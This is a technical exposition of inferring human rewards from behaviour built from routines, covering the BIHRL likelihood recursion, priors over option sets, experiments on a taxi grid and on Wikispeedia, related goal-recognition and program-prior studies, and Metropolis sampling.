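Suppose the observer knows the option set $\omega$ and the value of $\beta$. The Boltzmann rule in BIHRL needs the value of each option, which Sutton and colleagues showed how to calculate from two quantities. One is $r(s,o)$, the discounted reward the driver can expect while option $o$ runs from state $s$. The other is $p_\gamma(s' \mid s,o)$, the probability that the option ends in $s'$, with an ending after $k$ steps counted at $\gamma^k$ of its probability. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for instance, an ending after five steps counts at 59%. The values then satisfy

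$$Q_{\theta,\omega}(s,o) = r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p_\gamma(s' \mid s,o) \sum_{o' \in \omega} P(o' \mid s',\theta,\omega)\, Q_{\theta,\omega}(s',o').$$

The inner sum is the value of arriving in $s'$ and choosing again. It contains the driver's choice probabilities, which depend on the values, so the observer has to find values and probabilities that are consistent with each other. Cundy and Filan call a policy that meets this condition self-consistent. The usual method, value iteration, starts from a guess and updates it until it stops changing. More than one self-consistent solution may exist, but Cundy and Filan noticed no problems from this in practice.

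The observer also needs to know how likely an option is to produce the moves on record. Number the observed states $s_0$ to $s_T$, and let $a_t$ be the action taken in $s_t$. Let $E_o(i,j)$ be the probability that option $o$, started at step $i$, produces exactly the observed moves up to step $j$ and then ends. Cundy and Filan call this the consistent-exit distribution. If $\pi_o$ is the option's policy and $\alpha_o(s)$ is its chance of ending on arrival in $s$, then

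$$E_o(i,j) = \alpha_o(s_j) \prod_{t=i}^{j-1} \pi_o(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_{t=i+1}^{j-1} \big(1 - \alpha_o(s_t)\big).$$

The option has to pick every observed action, keep running at each state in between, and stop at $s_j$. If actions have random effects, the full probability also includes the chance that each action led to the next state. These chances are the same for every option and every reward, so they cancel. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (Fox, Stoica and colleagues, 2017) notes this for a similar model. The observer still needs these chances to compute the Q-values.

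In the taxi grid, a taxi two cells north of B can reach the workplace by three equally short routes, because the one eastward move can come first, second or last. If the driver's routine always makes that move first, $E_o$ is 1 for the route "east, south, south" and 0 for the other two. An observer who wrongly believes the routine makes the eastward move last would conclude that this driver cannot have used it. It is safer to assume a routine that picks at random between equally good moves. Such a routine takes "east, south, south" half the time and each of the other two routes a quarter of the time.

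An option-trajectory is a sequence of options that could lie behind the observed path. It cuts the path into stretches, at steps $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_K = T$, and assigns an option $o_k$ to each stretch. The likelihood adds up the probabilities of all of them:

$$P(D \mid \theta, \omega) = \sum_{\text{option-trajectories}} \; \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(o_k \mid s_{t_{k-1}}, \theta, \omega)\, E_{o_k}(t_{k-1}, t_k).$$

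If $\omega$ contains only primitive actions, only one option-trajectory fits the path, and the formula reduces to the BIRL likelihood. The observer multiplies the likelihoods of separate journeys.

### Why routines get a higher β

Cundy and Filan allowed options that follow a fixed policy and options in which the agent chooses each step by a Boltzmann rule. The rule's parameter $\beta_o$ is larger than the $\beta$ that governs the choice between options. They made $\beta_o$ larger because people can count on well-practised skills to give the result they expect. Someone who drives to work every day rarely takes a wrong turn, but may still decide to drive on a day when the train would be quicker.

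They used $\beta = 0.4$ and $\beta_o = 3$ to describe players of Wikispeedia, an online game in which people click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. Suppose that at every step the right move is worth one unit more than the only alternative. With a parameter of 0.4, a person makes the right move 60% of the time and gets six in a row right about 5% of the time. With a parameter of 3, the figures are 95% and 75%. If $\beta_o$ were as low as $\beta$, people would often stray partway through their routines, so having a routine would be worth little. In early trials on the game, the exact value of $\beta_o$ made little difference as long as it was well above $\beta$.

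A high $\beta_o$ also makes hidden routines easier to detect. A person who carries out a routine reliably nearly always takes one of a few direct routes, so whether a path follows one of them is good evidence of whether the person used the routine.

### Listing every explanation

Cundy and Filan's Procedure 1 builds a complete list of the option-trajectories that fit a path. The observer keeps a separate list for each step, containing the sequences of options that could have brought the driver there with a new choice to make. At the start of the path, the only entry is the empty sequence, with probability 1. The observer then works forward:

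1. At step $i$, find every option $o$ and later step $j$ for which $E_o(i,j)$ is not zero.
2. Copy all the sequences on the list for step $i$, and add $o$ to the end of each copy.
3. Multiply each copy's probability by $E_o(i,j)$, and put the copies on the list for step $j$.

At the end of the path, the last list contains every complete explanation. The observer multiplies each explanation's probability by the Boltzmann probabilities of the choices in it, and adds up the results.

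For example, suppose a person starts in the leftmost cell of a four-cell corridor and moves right three times. Under the reward the observer is testing, the person chooses "right" with probability 0.4, "go to end" with probability 0.4 and "left" with probability 0.2 in each cell. "Go to end" is a routine that moves right until it reaches the last cell. The list for the second cell contains only the sequence "right", and the list for the third contains only "right, right". The list for the last cell has four entries.

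| Options the person chose | Probability |
|---|---|
| right, right, right | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 |
| right, right, go to end | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 |
| right, go to end | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| go to end | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.688 |

With a single routine, a path of $T$ steps has only $T + 1$ explanations. If the person instead has a separate routine for going to each cell, three steps right have 13 explanations, and 20 steps in a longer corridor have about 166 million. Cundy and Filan similarly estimated that there are $n^m$ option-trajectories in a world with $m$ landmarks, each of which the driver can reach by a routine from $n$ other states. With four starting states per landmark, that comes to 1,024 for five landmarks and more than a million for ten. They concluded that the computation BIHRL requires grows exponentially with the number of states, since people can in principle make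 any state their destination.

In their experiments on the Wikispeedia data, they left out all paths longer than 20 steps, fewer than 0.3% of the total, because of "computation difficulties". They also considered dropping improbable sequences as the lists grew, but warned that this would require great confidence in the model of human behaviour, because a faulty model could lead the observer to discard the sequence the person used.

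### Adding up without a list

The observer wants only the total, and can get it much more cheaply. Call a moment when one option has ended and the person is about to pick another a choice point. Let $F(j)$ be the probability that the person produces the first $j$ steps of the path and is at a choice point at step $j$. Set $F(0) = 1$. For every later step,

$$F(j) = \sum_{i<j} F(i) \sum_{o \in \omega} P(o \mid s_i, \theta, \omega)\, E_o(i,j).$$

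Each term covers the cases in which the last option began at step $i$. To reach step $j$ this way, the person must have been at a choice point at step $i$ and chosen an option there, and that option must have reproduced the path from $i$ to $j$. Every option-trajectory has exactly one last option, so the formula counts each once, and $F(T)$ is the likelihood.

In the corridor, the only way to be at a choice point in the second cell is to have chosen "right", so $F(1) = 0.4$. For the same reason, $F(2) = 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. The last option to reach the final cell may have begun in any of the first three cells, and from the third cell either "right" or "go to end" will do:

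$$F(3) = 0.16 \times (0.4 + 0.4) + 0.4 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.4 = 0.688.$$

This matches the total from the list. The calculation is shorter because two explanations both begin with "right, right", so the bracket can combine them.

The recursion can merge explanations in this way because the person's next choice depends only on the current state. Two people at a choice point in the same cell have the same probability of each continuation, even if one arrived by single moves and the other by a routine. Sutton and colleagues proved the underlying general fact that where an option ends, how long it takes and how much reward it brings depend only on the option and the state where it began. If people's choices also depended on the past, for example because they avoid repeating the routine they have just finished, the observer would need a separate total for each relevant history.

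A path of $T$ steps has $T(T+1)/2$ pairs of an earlier and a later step, and the observer checks each option once for each pair. The number of checks therefore grows with the square of the path's length times the number of options. A 20-step path has 210 pairs, compared with the 166 million explanations in the example above. Procedure 1 already goes through the same pairs and options, so it only needs to multiply in the choice probabilities as it goes and store one running total at each step instead of a list. The observer can then compute the likelihood without the list and without dropping improbable sequences, although Cundy and Filan were right about the list's size.

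The observer still has to solve for the Q-values again for every candidate reward, and Cundy and Filan found that this took up by far the largest part of the computation in Wikispeedia. The $E_o(i,j)$ require less computation because the observer can calculate them once and reuse them for every reward, provided the routines do not change with the reward. The recursion also applies to a given option set, so it does not address the problem of how many option sets are possible.

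### Why shortcuts fail

One shortcut is to multiply the probabilities of the individual moves, as BIRL does. In each of the first three cells of the corridor, a person choosing an option picks one that leads right with probability 0.8, so the shortcut gives $0.8^3 = 0.512$. The true probability, 0.688, is higher because someone who has moved right may be partway through "go to end", in which case the next move is certain. The following table separates the two possibilities.

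| Moves right so far | At a choice point | Partway through "go to end" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0 | 0.688 |

Dividing each total by the previous one gives the chance that the next move is to the right, which rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and then to about 0.96. Each move to the right makes it more likely that the person is following the routine.

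Another shortcut is to keep only the most probable explanation, which the observer can find by replacing the sums in the recursion with maxima. In this example, that explanation is "go to end" from the start, with probability 0.4. It may be a useful guess about what the person was doing, but it leaves out 42% of the likelihood. The share left out can differ between rewards, so the shortcut can distort comparisons between them.

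### When the record starts or stops midway

Using $F(T)$ as the likelihood assumes that an option ended exactly when the record did. This is safe for a completed taxi trip, since delivering the passenger ends the episode and any option still running. It is not safe for an unfinished journey. Suppose the observer has seen only the first two moves in the corridor. Their probability is 0.72, but $F(2)$ is only 0.16, because it omits everyone who is still partway through "go to end". To correct this, the observer adds the probability of each option that could have produced the moves since step $i$ and is still running:

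$$P(D \mid \theta,\omega) = F(T) + \sum_{i<T} F(i) \sum_{o \in \omega} P(o \mid s_i,\theta,\omega)\, U_o(i,T).$$

$U_o(i,T)$ is the same as $E_o(i,T)$ except that the option continues at $s_T$ instead of stopping. Procedure 1, as printed, returns only sequences that end at the last observed step, so it would give 0.16. Leaving out unfinished options matters most when predicting where someone is going, as when Cundy and Filan guessed a Wikispeedia player's target from the first few clicks. A person heading somewhere distant is likely to be partway through an option, so the omission can make the rewards that would explain a long journey seem less likely.

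The start of the record raises a similar problem. Setting $F(0) = 1$ assumes that the observer began watching at a choice point, but a traffic camera may first record a taxi halfway to the station. Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, allow for an option already running when the record starts and guess the probability of each possibility. They proved that, under their assumptions, the error this guess adds to their estimates vanishes as the record gets longer, though it may still be large for a journey of a few steps.

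### The same recursion in option learning

Statisticians have long used recursions like this for hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and influences what an observer sees. Here the unseen state is the option the person is following. The standard method for fitting these models, the Baum–Welch algorithm, combines a forward pass like the one above with a backward pass from the end of the record. Several groups have used it to learn options from demonstrations, usually by alternating between estimating the hidden options and improving the model. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example.

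The backward pass helps the observer infer which option was running at a given step. Let $B(j)$ be the probability that someone at a choice point at step $j$ goes on to produce the rest of the path. Given the whole path, the probability that step $j$ was a choice point is then $F(j)B(j)/F(T)$. After one move right in the corridor, the chance that the person is at a choice point is 0.5. Once the observer has seen all three moves, the chance that the second cell was a choice point falls to $0.4 \times 0.72 / 0.688$, or 0.42, because the later moves are slightly more likely if a routine was already under way. Zhang and Paschalidis found an error at this stage in an earlier algorithm, which omitted the dependence of later states on the current option.

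Fox and colleagues use a version that keeps one number for each option that might be running and updates these numbers at each step. They report that the amount of computation grows with the length of the path times the square of the number of options, so this version suits long paths better than the recursion for $F$. However, it requires that an option's moves and its chance of ending depend only on the current state. The recursion for $F$ also works for a routine such as "follow the main road for ten minutes", where the driver's behaviour depends on how long the routine has been running, as long as the observer accounts for that time when calculating $E_o(i,j)$.

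These methods learn how often people choose each option in each state without explaining those choices, so they don't require knowledge of how actions affect the world. BIHRL replaces the learned frequencies with Boltzmann probabilities derived from a candidate reward, so the same calculation provides evidence about what the person wants.

Routines can also contain other routines, as when "go shopping" includes "drive to the centre". In *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (2002), Bui, Venkatesh and West studied an observer who knows such a hierarchy and tries to work out which routine is running at every level from noisy observations. In general, the observer would need a table of probabilities whose size grows exponentially with the number of levels. But they showed that a compact description is enough if the observer sees the states exactly and knows when each routine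 started and ended. For the general case, they combined exact calculation with random sampling so that the number of sampled quantities does not grow with the number of levels. They applied the method to people's movements in video surveillance data but did not infer rewards.

### The taxi experiment with known options

Cundy and Filan tested BIHRL on the taxi grid. They chose a set of penalty-free cells as the true reward and simulated five trips by a driver who plans with routines. One observer used BIHRL and knew the driver's routines, and the other used BIRL. The prior gave equal probability to each possible number of penalty-free cells. Cundy and Filan estimated the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from a distribution using a random walk.

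As the number of trips grew, the BIHRL observer stayed confident in the true reward, while the BIRL observer became increasingly sure that it was wrong. More data made the BIRL observer's inference worse because the driver's habits produced the same kind of misleading evidence on each trip. For example, suppose a false reward has no penalties on the cells along the driver's usual detours. If a typical trip is three times as probable under this reward as under the true one, to an observer who doesn't know about the driver's routines, then five such trips shift that observer's odds towards the false reward by a factor of $3^5 = 243$.

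BIHRL had a large advantage in this test, since the simulated driver behaved exactly as the model assumes and the observer had the correct list of routines. Its success shows that the method can recover a reward under ideal conditions. BIRL's failure is more informative, because it shows that ignoring routines can be enough to lead an observer away from the true reward, even in a 25-cell world. Both results come from a single true reward and five trips. The reported error bars cover only randomness in the MCMC sampler, so they don't show how much the results would vary with other rewards or drivers.

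## How many option sets there are, and which are plausible

An observer who does not know a driver's routines can average over all the option sets the driver might have, giving more weight to the more probable ones. The earlier taxi table did this with two choice sets. For option sets, the rule is

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta) \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, P(D \mid \theta, \omega).$$

Here $P(\omega)$ is the prior over option sets, and the recursion for hidden options gives the likelihoods. This prior assumes that routines are independent of preferences. If they are dependent, for example because people who love taxis seldom own a bicycle, the observer needs $P(\omega \mid \theta)$ instead.

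The observer can also compute a separate posterior over rewards for each option set and average them, but must weight each one by the probability of its option set given the behaviour. Cundy and Filan's published formula uses the prior probabilities instead. For the earlier taxi ride, with even odds that the passenger considered cycling, their formula would give "taxi-lover" a probability of 72% instead of 63%, because it leaves out the evidence the ride provides about whether the passenger considered cycling. The algorithm they describe does not have this problem, because it multiplies the prior by the likelihood.

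### Counting the sets

Every option needs a policy, and a deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A corridor of three cells where the only moves are left and right has $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ such policies. In general there are $|A|^{|S|}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. Cundy and Filan write $|S|^{|A|}$, which reverses the base and exponent and would give nine for the corridor.

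The reversal makes the problem look much smaller than it is. With four moves and 25 cells, the taxi grid has $4^{25}$ movement policies, or about $10^{15}$, but the printed formula gives 390,625. For the full task, with 500 states and six actions, the correct count is about $10^{389}$, but the printed formula gives about $10^{16}$.

An option set either contains a given option or leaves it out, so $N$ options form $2^N$ sets. For the movement policies alone, $2^N$ has about 340 trillion digits. If the driver also either can or cannot start the option in each cell, and the option either always or never ends there, each cell has $4 \times 2 \times 2 = 16$ possible settings, which gives $16^{25}$, or about $10^{30}$, options. If an option can also end with some probability between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many options.

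Many of these options are the same in practice. If an option can start in only one cell and always ends after one move, its policy in the other 24 cells makes no difference. Even without these duplicates, the list is too long to manage, since there are about a million different sequences of ten moves.

The number of possible option sets falls quickly if the observer restricts what an option can be. Suppose every option has the form "go to cell x" and follows a fixed shortest route. The destination then determines the policy and the stopping rule, and the driver can start the option anywhere.

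| Options the observer allows on the taxi grid | Number of options | Number of option sets |
|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic movement policy | about $10^{15}$ | a number with 340 trillion digits |
| "Go to cell x", for any cell | 25 | 33,554,432 |
| "Go to cell x", for 16 cells near the landmarks | 16 | 65,536 |
| The same 16 options, at most three at a time | 16 | 697 |

Cundy and Filan used the prior in the last row when they inferred the driver's options and reward together. They left out the nine cells in the middle of the grid because a driver would have little reason to go there. The 697 sets are the empty set, 16 sets with one option, 120 with two and 560 with three. Pairing these sets with the 68,406 possible rewards gives about 48 million combinations, few enough for a simple sampling method to explore.

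The prior gives all 697 sets the same probability, which is a strong assumption. Most of the sets contain three routines, so it puts 80% probability on the driver having exactly three and only 0.14% on the driver having none, as BIRL assumes. An observer who considered every number of routines from zero to three equally likely would give the empty set a probability of 25%. The prior also rules out any driver with a fourth routine or a habitual detour. The 697 sets include the simulated driver's real routines, but an observer of a real driver could not be sure that the sets they considered included the right one.

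### How the size of the space affects the answer

A large space of options takes longer to search and changes how much evidence the observer needs. The driver in the earlier example makes six moves in a row, a sequence with probability 0.004 for someone who decides step by step and 0.3 for someone with a routine that produces it. Suppose the observer knows that the driver has exactly one routine and where it starts and ends, but considers all $4^{25}$ policies equally likely. If the six moves begin in six different cells, only one policy in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ produces them all.

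Seeing the sequence once multiplies the odds in favour of such a routine by 73, which raises its probability from 0.02% to 1.8%. A second identical trip raises it to 57%. If the observer instead considers 16 equally likely routines, only one of which produces these moves, a single trip raises that routine's probability from 6% to 83%.

A narrow prior therefore lets the observer learn from much less behaviour, provided the list contains the right routine. If it does not, the observer has to explain the trip by a wrong routine or a wrong reward. But for any path there is a policy that reproduces it exactly, so an observer who ignored the prior and chose the routine that fits best could explain every trip as a habit, however odd the route, and would learn little about what the driver wants.

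### Wikispeedia: one number in place of a set

Wikispeedia, the game of clicking from one Wikipedia article to another, has many more possible destinations than the taxi grid. The *Wikispeedia navigation paths* dataset in Stanford's SNAP collection contains 4,604 articles, 119,882 links and 51,318 finished games. Cundy and Filan assumed that all players have routines for reaching the same $m$ pages, the ones that appear most often in the data, instead of inferring which pages each player knows how to reach. They estimated $m$ along with $\beta$.

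In their model, each click subtracts 1 point, reaching the target article adds 20, and the discount factor is 0.9. The five most visited pages were United States, Europe, United Kingdom, England and Earth, so a player with $m = 5$ has a routine for reaching each of these and otherwise chooses one link at a time. They left out games in which the player used the back button, since the player's options would then depend on earlier pages. They also ignored articles without outgoing links.

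They divided the remaining games into two halves and used one half to choose the values of $m$ and $\beta$ that make the observed paths most probable. This means minimising

$$-\sum_i \log P(D_i \mid \theta_i, m, \beta),$$

where $D_i$ is the path in game $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its target, which is known for these games. Each term is a marginal likelihood, because it sums over all the ways the player could have combined routines and single clicks.

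The best fit had about 150 routines and $\beta = 0.4$, with about half the loss of the fit without routines. Because the loss is a sum of logarithms, halving it means the typical probability of a path rises to its square root, for example from one in a million to one in a thousand. Without routines, changing $\beta$ made almost no difference to the fit. Cundy and Filan thought it reasonable that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly.

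They used the other half of the games to test how well the model could guess a player's target from the first few clicks. In this test, which comes from *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (West and Leskovec, 2012), an algorithm has to pick the true target out of two articles that are the same number of clicks from the last page it has seen. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model averaged 62% accuracy without routines and 66% with them.

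BIHRL did about as well as a simple baseline from West and Leskovec, which picks the article whose text is more similar to the last page. It did worse than their best method, which uses hand-designed features such as how many links a page has and whether a click brought the player closer to the target. That method was right 80% of the time after three clicks. The comparison is a little unfair to BIHRL, which does not use the articles' text.

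The improvement from 62% to 66% is modest, but it was measured on human games that were not used to choose $m$ and $\beta$. It is less clear that routines caused the improvement, because the list of popular pages gives the model information that the version without routines lacks. West and Leskovec found that most players first go to a page with many links and then follow related topics towards the target. A model with no routines but a small bonus for visiting popular pages might therefore do as well, but Cundy and Filan did not test one.

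The study also did not infer any individual player's options. A shared list of 150 pages might fit best even if each player knew only a few dozen pages and those pages differed between players. There are about $4 \times 10^{285}$ ways to choose 150 pages from 4,604, but only one if they must be the 150 most popular. The data on each person are also very limited. When West and Leskovec analysed the game, they had a little over 30,000 paths from about 9,400 internet addresses, or roughly three per address. Three short paths are not enough to identify which 150 pages someone knows, so any estimate for an individual would depend almost entirely on the prior.

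### Writing the routines down in advance

In some settings, a designer can list the routines by hand. Researchers in goal recognition, who try to infer what someone is doing from their actions so far, have long used plan libraries, which list the steps in each activity. A related format, the hierarchical task network, describes how each action changes the world and gives rules for breaking a large task into smaller ones. "Make soup", for instance, might break down into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking.

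Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, used such networks to compute probabilities over goals. Their model of behaviour has three stages:

1. The person breaks the goal down into actions. Where the network offers several ways to do a task, a Boltzmann rule favours the cheaper ones.
2. The person puts the actions in order, choosing at random among those that are possible at each point.
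3. The observer sees some of the actions, without knowing how much of the plan the person has completed.

Summing over every breakdown and ordering would take too long, so the method compares two plans for each goal: the best plan that includes the observed actions, and the best plan when the observations are ignored. If the first is nearly as good as the second, the behaviour is unsurprising for someone with that goal. A standard planning program finds the plans, using lowest cost as a stand-in for highest probability.

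They tested the method on a simulated kitchen with 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts, which gives more than 1,000 possible meals. They compared it with an earlier system that looks for the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and returns a single goal.

| Share of actions seen | True meal ranked first | True meal in the top three | Earlier system correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 19.8% | 6.0% |
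| 40% | 44.0% | 71.8% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 97.4% | 80.9% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 96.3% | 91.5% |

The probabilistic method's first choice was better than the earlier system's early in the plan and worse later. The simulated cooks always followed the lowest-cost plan, as the earlier system assumes, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow for people who do not. Their method scores only five candidate meals, which the planner selects by cost. When it had seen 20% of the actions, the true meal was among the five 22% of the time, so in most cases better probabilities could not have ranked it first.

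A library has to cover everything the person might do. Zhang and colleagues showed this by adding one action to a record of someone cooking spaghetti carbonara. When the cook added milk to a second pan, the earlier system inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the cook added spaghetti to a third pan, the system found no explanation. Inferring the pudding is the same kind of error as the penalty-free streets in the taxi example, since in both the observer explains an unfamiliar action by something the person supposedly wants.

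Their model can in principle treat such actions as irrelevant and lower the probability of the goal instead of ruling it out, but they did not test this because they had no planner that could do it. The method also chooses from a fixed list of goals, whereas reward inference has to consider how much a person values each outcome. And it gives everyone the same library, so it cannot represent two cooks with different habits.

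### Favouring short programs and reused routines

Another approach allows any routine but makes complicated ones less probable. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) studied which routines people create. Participants played a version of Lightbot, a puzzle game in which the player writes a program that guides a robot across a grid to switch on lights. A program is built from five basic actions, such as walking and turning left, and up to four subroutines, which are named sequences it can reuse. Because participants wrote the subroutines themselves, the researchers did not have to guess them from the robot's movements.

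The number of possible programs is again enormous. One puzzle has a common solution of 18 actions, and there are $5^{18}$ sequences of that length, or nearly 4 trillion. Correa and colleagues compared several priors over the programs that solve each puzzle. The simplest penalises every action the robot takes. Another penalises every instruction the player writes:

$$P(\text{program}) \propto \exp\big(-\lambda \times \text{number of instructions}\big).$$

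The fitted $\lambda$ was about 1, so each extra instruction makes a program about 2.7 times less probable. Using a subroutine three times can save instructions, so this prior favours reuse indirectly. A third prior favours reuse directly, through a Dirichlet process that makes a subroutine more likely to appear again each time the program uses it.

Two solutions to the 18-action puzzle, both with 13 instructions, illustrate the difference. The more common one takes 18 actions and uses its subroutine three times, while the less common one takes 15 actions and uses it twice. A preference for fewer actions would favour the less common solution, and a preference for fewer instructions would favour neither. The reuse prior, with typical settings, makes the more common solution 3.3 times as probable as the other.

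The journal version of the paper (Correa et al., 2025) compares the priors on ten puzzles and 171 people with little or no programming training. The table shows the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises models with more adjustable parameters, so lower values are better.

| What the prior favours | Bayesian information criterion |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every program equally likely) | 43,419 |
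| Few instructions | 33,582 |
| Few actions | 31,769 |
| Few instructions and few actions | 30,549 |
| Reused subroutines | 26,987 |
| Reused subroutines and few actions | 25,680 |

The preference for reuse is striking because the experiment paid people more for shorter programs and did not reward reuse itself. However, before fitting the models, the researchers rewrote the programs in a standard form, partly by replacing repeated actions with a subroutine wherever possible. This could exaggerate reuse, although they report similar results when they controlled for the rewriting. The game also gives people empty subroutines to fill, which may encourage them to use more of them.

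This approach can infer a driver's options without a fixed list or an upper limit on the number of routines. But it needs a language for describing the routines, and the language determines which ones count as simple. From any cell in the right-hand column of the taxi grid, the instruction "south until the wall" takes the driver to work. In a language without "until", the same habit needs a different sequence of moves from each cell, so the prior would make it much less probable. The players also invented their subroutines within a few minutes to solve one puzzle. A habit acquired over years, for other purposes, may not be short or often reused in the behaviour the observer sees.

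### Favouring routines that make planning easier

If people form routines to save effort, an observer can give more weight to option sets that would save a lot of it. Someone who has four possible moves at each step and plans eight steps ahead by checking every sequence would have $4^8 = 65{,}536$ sequences to check. With three suitable routines added, the person may be able to reach the same place in two decisions, each with seven alternatives, which leaves 49 combinations. Too many routines make planning harder again, since with 150 the same two decisions would have 23,716 combinations. A prior based on planning effort therefore favours a small number of widely useful routines without a separate limit on how many there are.

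*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (2020) describes one way to save effort, in which a person groups neighbouring places into clusters, plans a route from cluster to cluster, and works out the details only for the cluster they are in. This requires less memory, and the person can set off before planning the whole route. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* (2016), which models people solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, uses a similar idea to define a prior over subgoals that favours states from which several efficient paths lead to possible goals.

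The experiments by Correa, Ho and colleagues on subgoals in networks support the general idea, since a model that weighed planning effort against route length predicted people's subgoals fairly well. But the observer has to know which tasks the person's routines are meant for. If the observer judges the taxi driver's routines by how much they help with passenger trips, "go to B" will look more useful than "go to work", because passengers want to go to B and the workplace is one cell too far. The prior would then favour the wrong routine. To avoid this, the observer would have to know that the driver also commutes.

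### Asking a language model for candidates

Language models offer a way to use general knowledge about people without writing it as a formula. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) had a robot learn household tasks from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, proposes short computer programs that might explain what the person was trying to do. Each program describes goals, subgoals and restrictions, such as putting the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size, and a separate planner works out the robot's movements.

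The planner also scores each program by how well it accounts for the demonstration. The score depends partly on whether the person's strategy was a sensible way to meet the program's goals, compared with alternatives the planner generates. It also depends on how specific the program is. If someone carries a mug upright, a program that requires this scores higher than one that only requires the mug to end up on a coaster, because few of the easy ways to move a mug keep it upright. The language model then receives the scores and proposes improved programs, and the process repeats.

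In a two-dimensional simulation with 35 tasks, Zandonati and colleagues compared this method with a version in which the language model evaluated its own proposals. After three demonstrations of tasks involving only spatial arrangements, the inferred program led to success in new scenes 59% of the time with the planner's scores and 22% without them. On tasks that also required counting or conditions, such as doing one thing if there is a triangle and another if not, the rates were 24% and 14%.

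The method also found the right program for three of four long tasks on a real robot arm, while the versions without the planner's scores found none. After three demonstrations, the programs produced the right plan in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% when the language model worked without the planner. Four tasks is a small sample, but the results in both settings suggest that a language model's proposals are much more useful when something else checks them against the behaviour.

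The method relies on the planner for the alternatives the person could have chosen. Zandonati and colleagues point out that a detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct plan would have been better without that subgoal. But the planner may find a direct plan that never occurred to the person, as in the bicycle problem. The planner's only actions are picking up, moving and placing objects, so the method cannot recognise a demonstration that uses any other skill.

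The programs describe a particular task rather than the routines a person generally has available. An observer could generate option sets in a similar way, by asking a language model which places a local taxi driver probably knows well and scoring each list with the BIHRL likelihood. The model would probably include the driver's workplace, which a prior based on passenger trips would miss. It would be less likely to include habits specific to one driver.

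Turning such proposals into a posterior raises two further problems. First, in Zandonati and colleagues' procedure, each program's weight depends only on its score, so an explanation gets extra weight if the language model proposes it several times in different words. Second, any explanation that the model never proposes gets a probability of zero. If each proposed list had an independent 2% chance of matching the driver's routines, there would be a 36% chance that none of 50 proposals matched. The weights of the proposed lists would still add up to 1, so the observer couldn't tell from them that the right list was missing.

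## Sampling option sets and rewards together

The prior for the taxi driver's routines allowed 697 option sets, which combine with the 68,406 possible rewards to make about 48 million pairs. Most of these pairs explain the driver's trips badly. Markov chain Monte Carlo spends little time on them because it moves randomly from pair to pair, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. The observer then estimates a reward's probability as the fraction of steps spent at pairs containing that reward, which automatically sums over the option sets.

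### Metropolis sampling

Let $x$ be the pair $(\theta, \omega)$ where the walk currently is, and let $f(x)$ be proportional to its posterior probability, so that $f(x) = P(D \mid \theta, \omega)\,P(\theta)\,P(\omega)$. The simplest method, Metropolis sampling, repeats four steps:

1. Pick a neighbour $z$ of $x$ at random.
2. Compute the ratio $f(z)/f(x)$.
3. If the ratio is at least 1, move to $z$. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, and stay at $x$ if the move fails.
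4. Record the current position, even if it has not changed.

The rule uses only ratios, so the observer doesn't have to compute the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, which would require a sum over all 48 million pairs. The repeated entries in step 4 matter because they give more weight to probable pairs.

The earlier taxi example is small enough to calculate by hand. The passenger was either neutral or a taxi-lover, and either had or had not considered cycling. If all four combinations were equally likely before we observed the ride, their posterior probabilities are these.

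| | Considered cycling | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.7% | 35.6% |
| Taxi-lover | 26.5% | 36.2% |

Suppose each step proposes changing either the sort of person or the choice set, with equal probability. For a neutral person, the move from "did not" to "considered cycling" has a ratio of 0.047/0.982, or 0.048, so the walk accepts it about once in every 21 times it is proposed. The walk always accepts the reverse move. Once the walk has settled down, the share of all steps that make the first move is 0.356 × 0.5 × 0.048 = 0.0085, and the share that make the reverse move is 0.017 × 0.5 × 1, which is also 0.0085. This equality, called detailed balance, holds between any two neighbours and keeps the proportions at their correct values.

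The simple rule works only if the walk is as likely to propose $z$ from $x$ as $x$ from $z$. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas (2024), in *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods*, give the general acceptance probability, known as the Metropolis–Hastings rule:

$$P(\text{accept } z) = \min\left(1,\; c \times \frac{f(z)}{f(x)}\right), \qquad \text{where } c = \frac{q(z,x)}{q(x,z)}.$$

Here $q(x,z)$ is the probability of proposing $z$ from $x$, and $c$ corrects for unequal proposals. If $x$ has $n(x)$ neighbours and the observer picks uniformly among them, $c$ is $n(x)/n(z)$. Without this correction, the walk would visit each position $x$ in proportion to $n(x)f(x)$ instead of $f(x)$.

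The first part of the record depends on where the walk started, so the observer usually discards it. Successive entries also resemble each other, which makes them less informative than independent samples. If neighbouring entries have a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further step, 10,000 steps are about as informative as 50 independent samples.

### PolicyWalk

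Ramachandran and Amir used this kind of walk for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, infers a reward for every state by moving between adjacent points on a grid of evenly spaced reward values.

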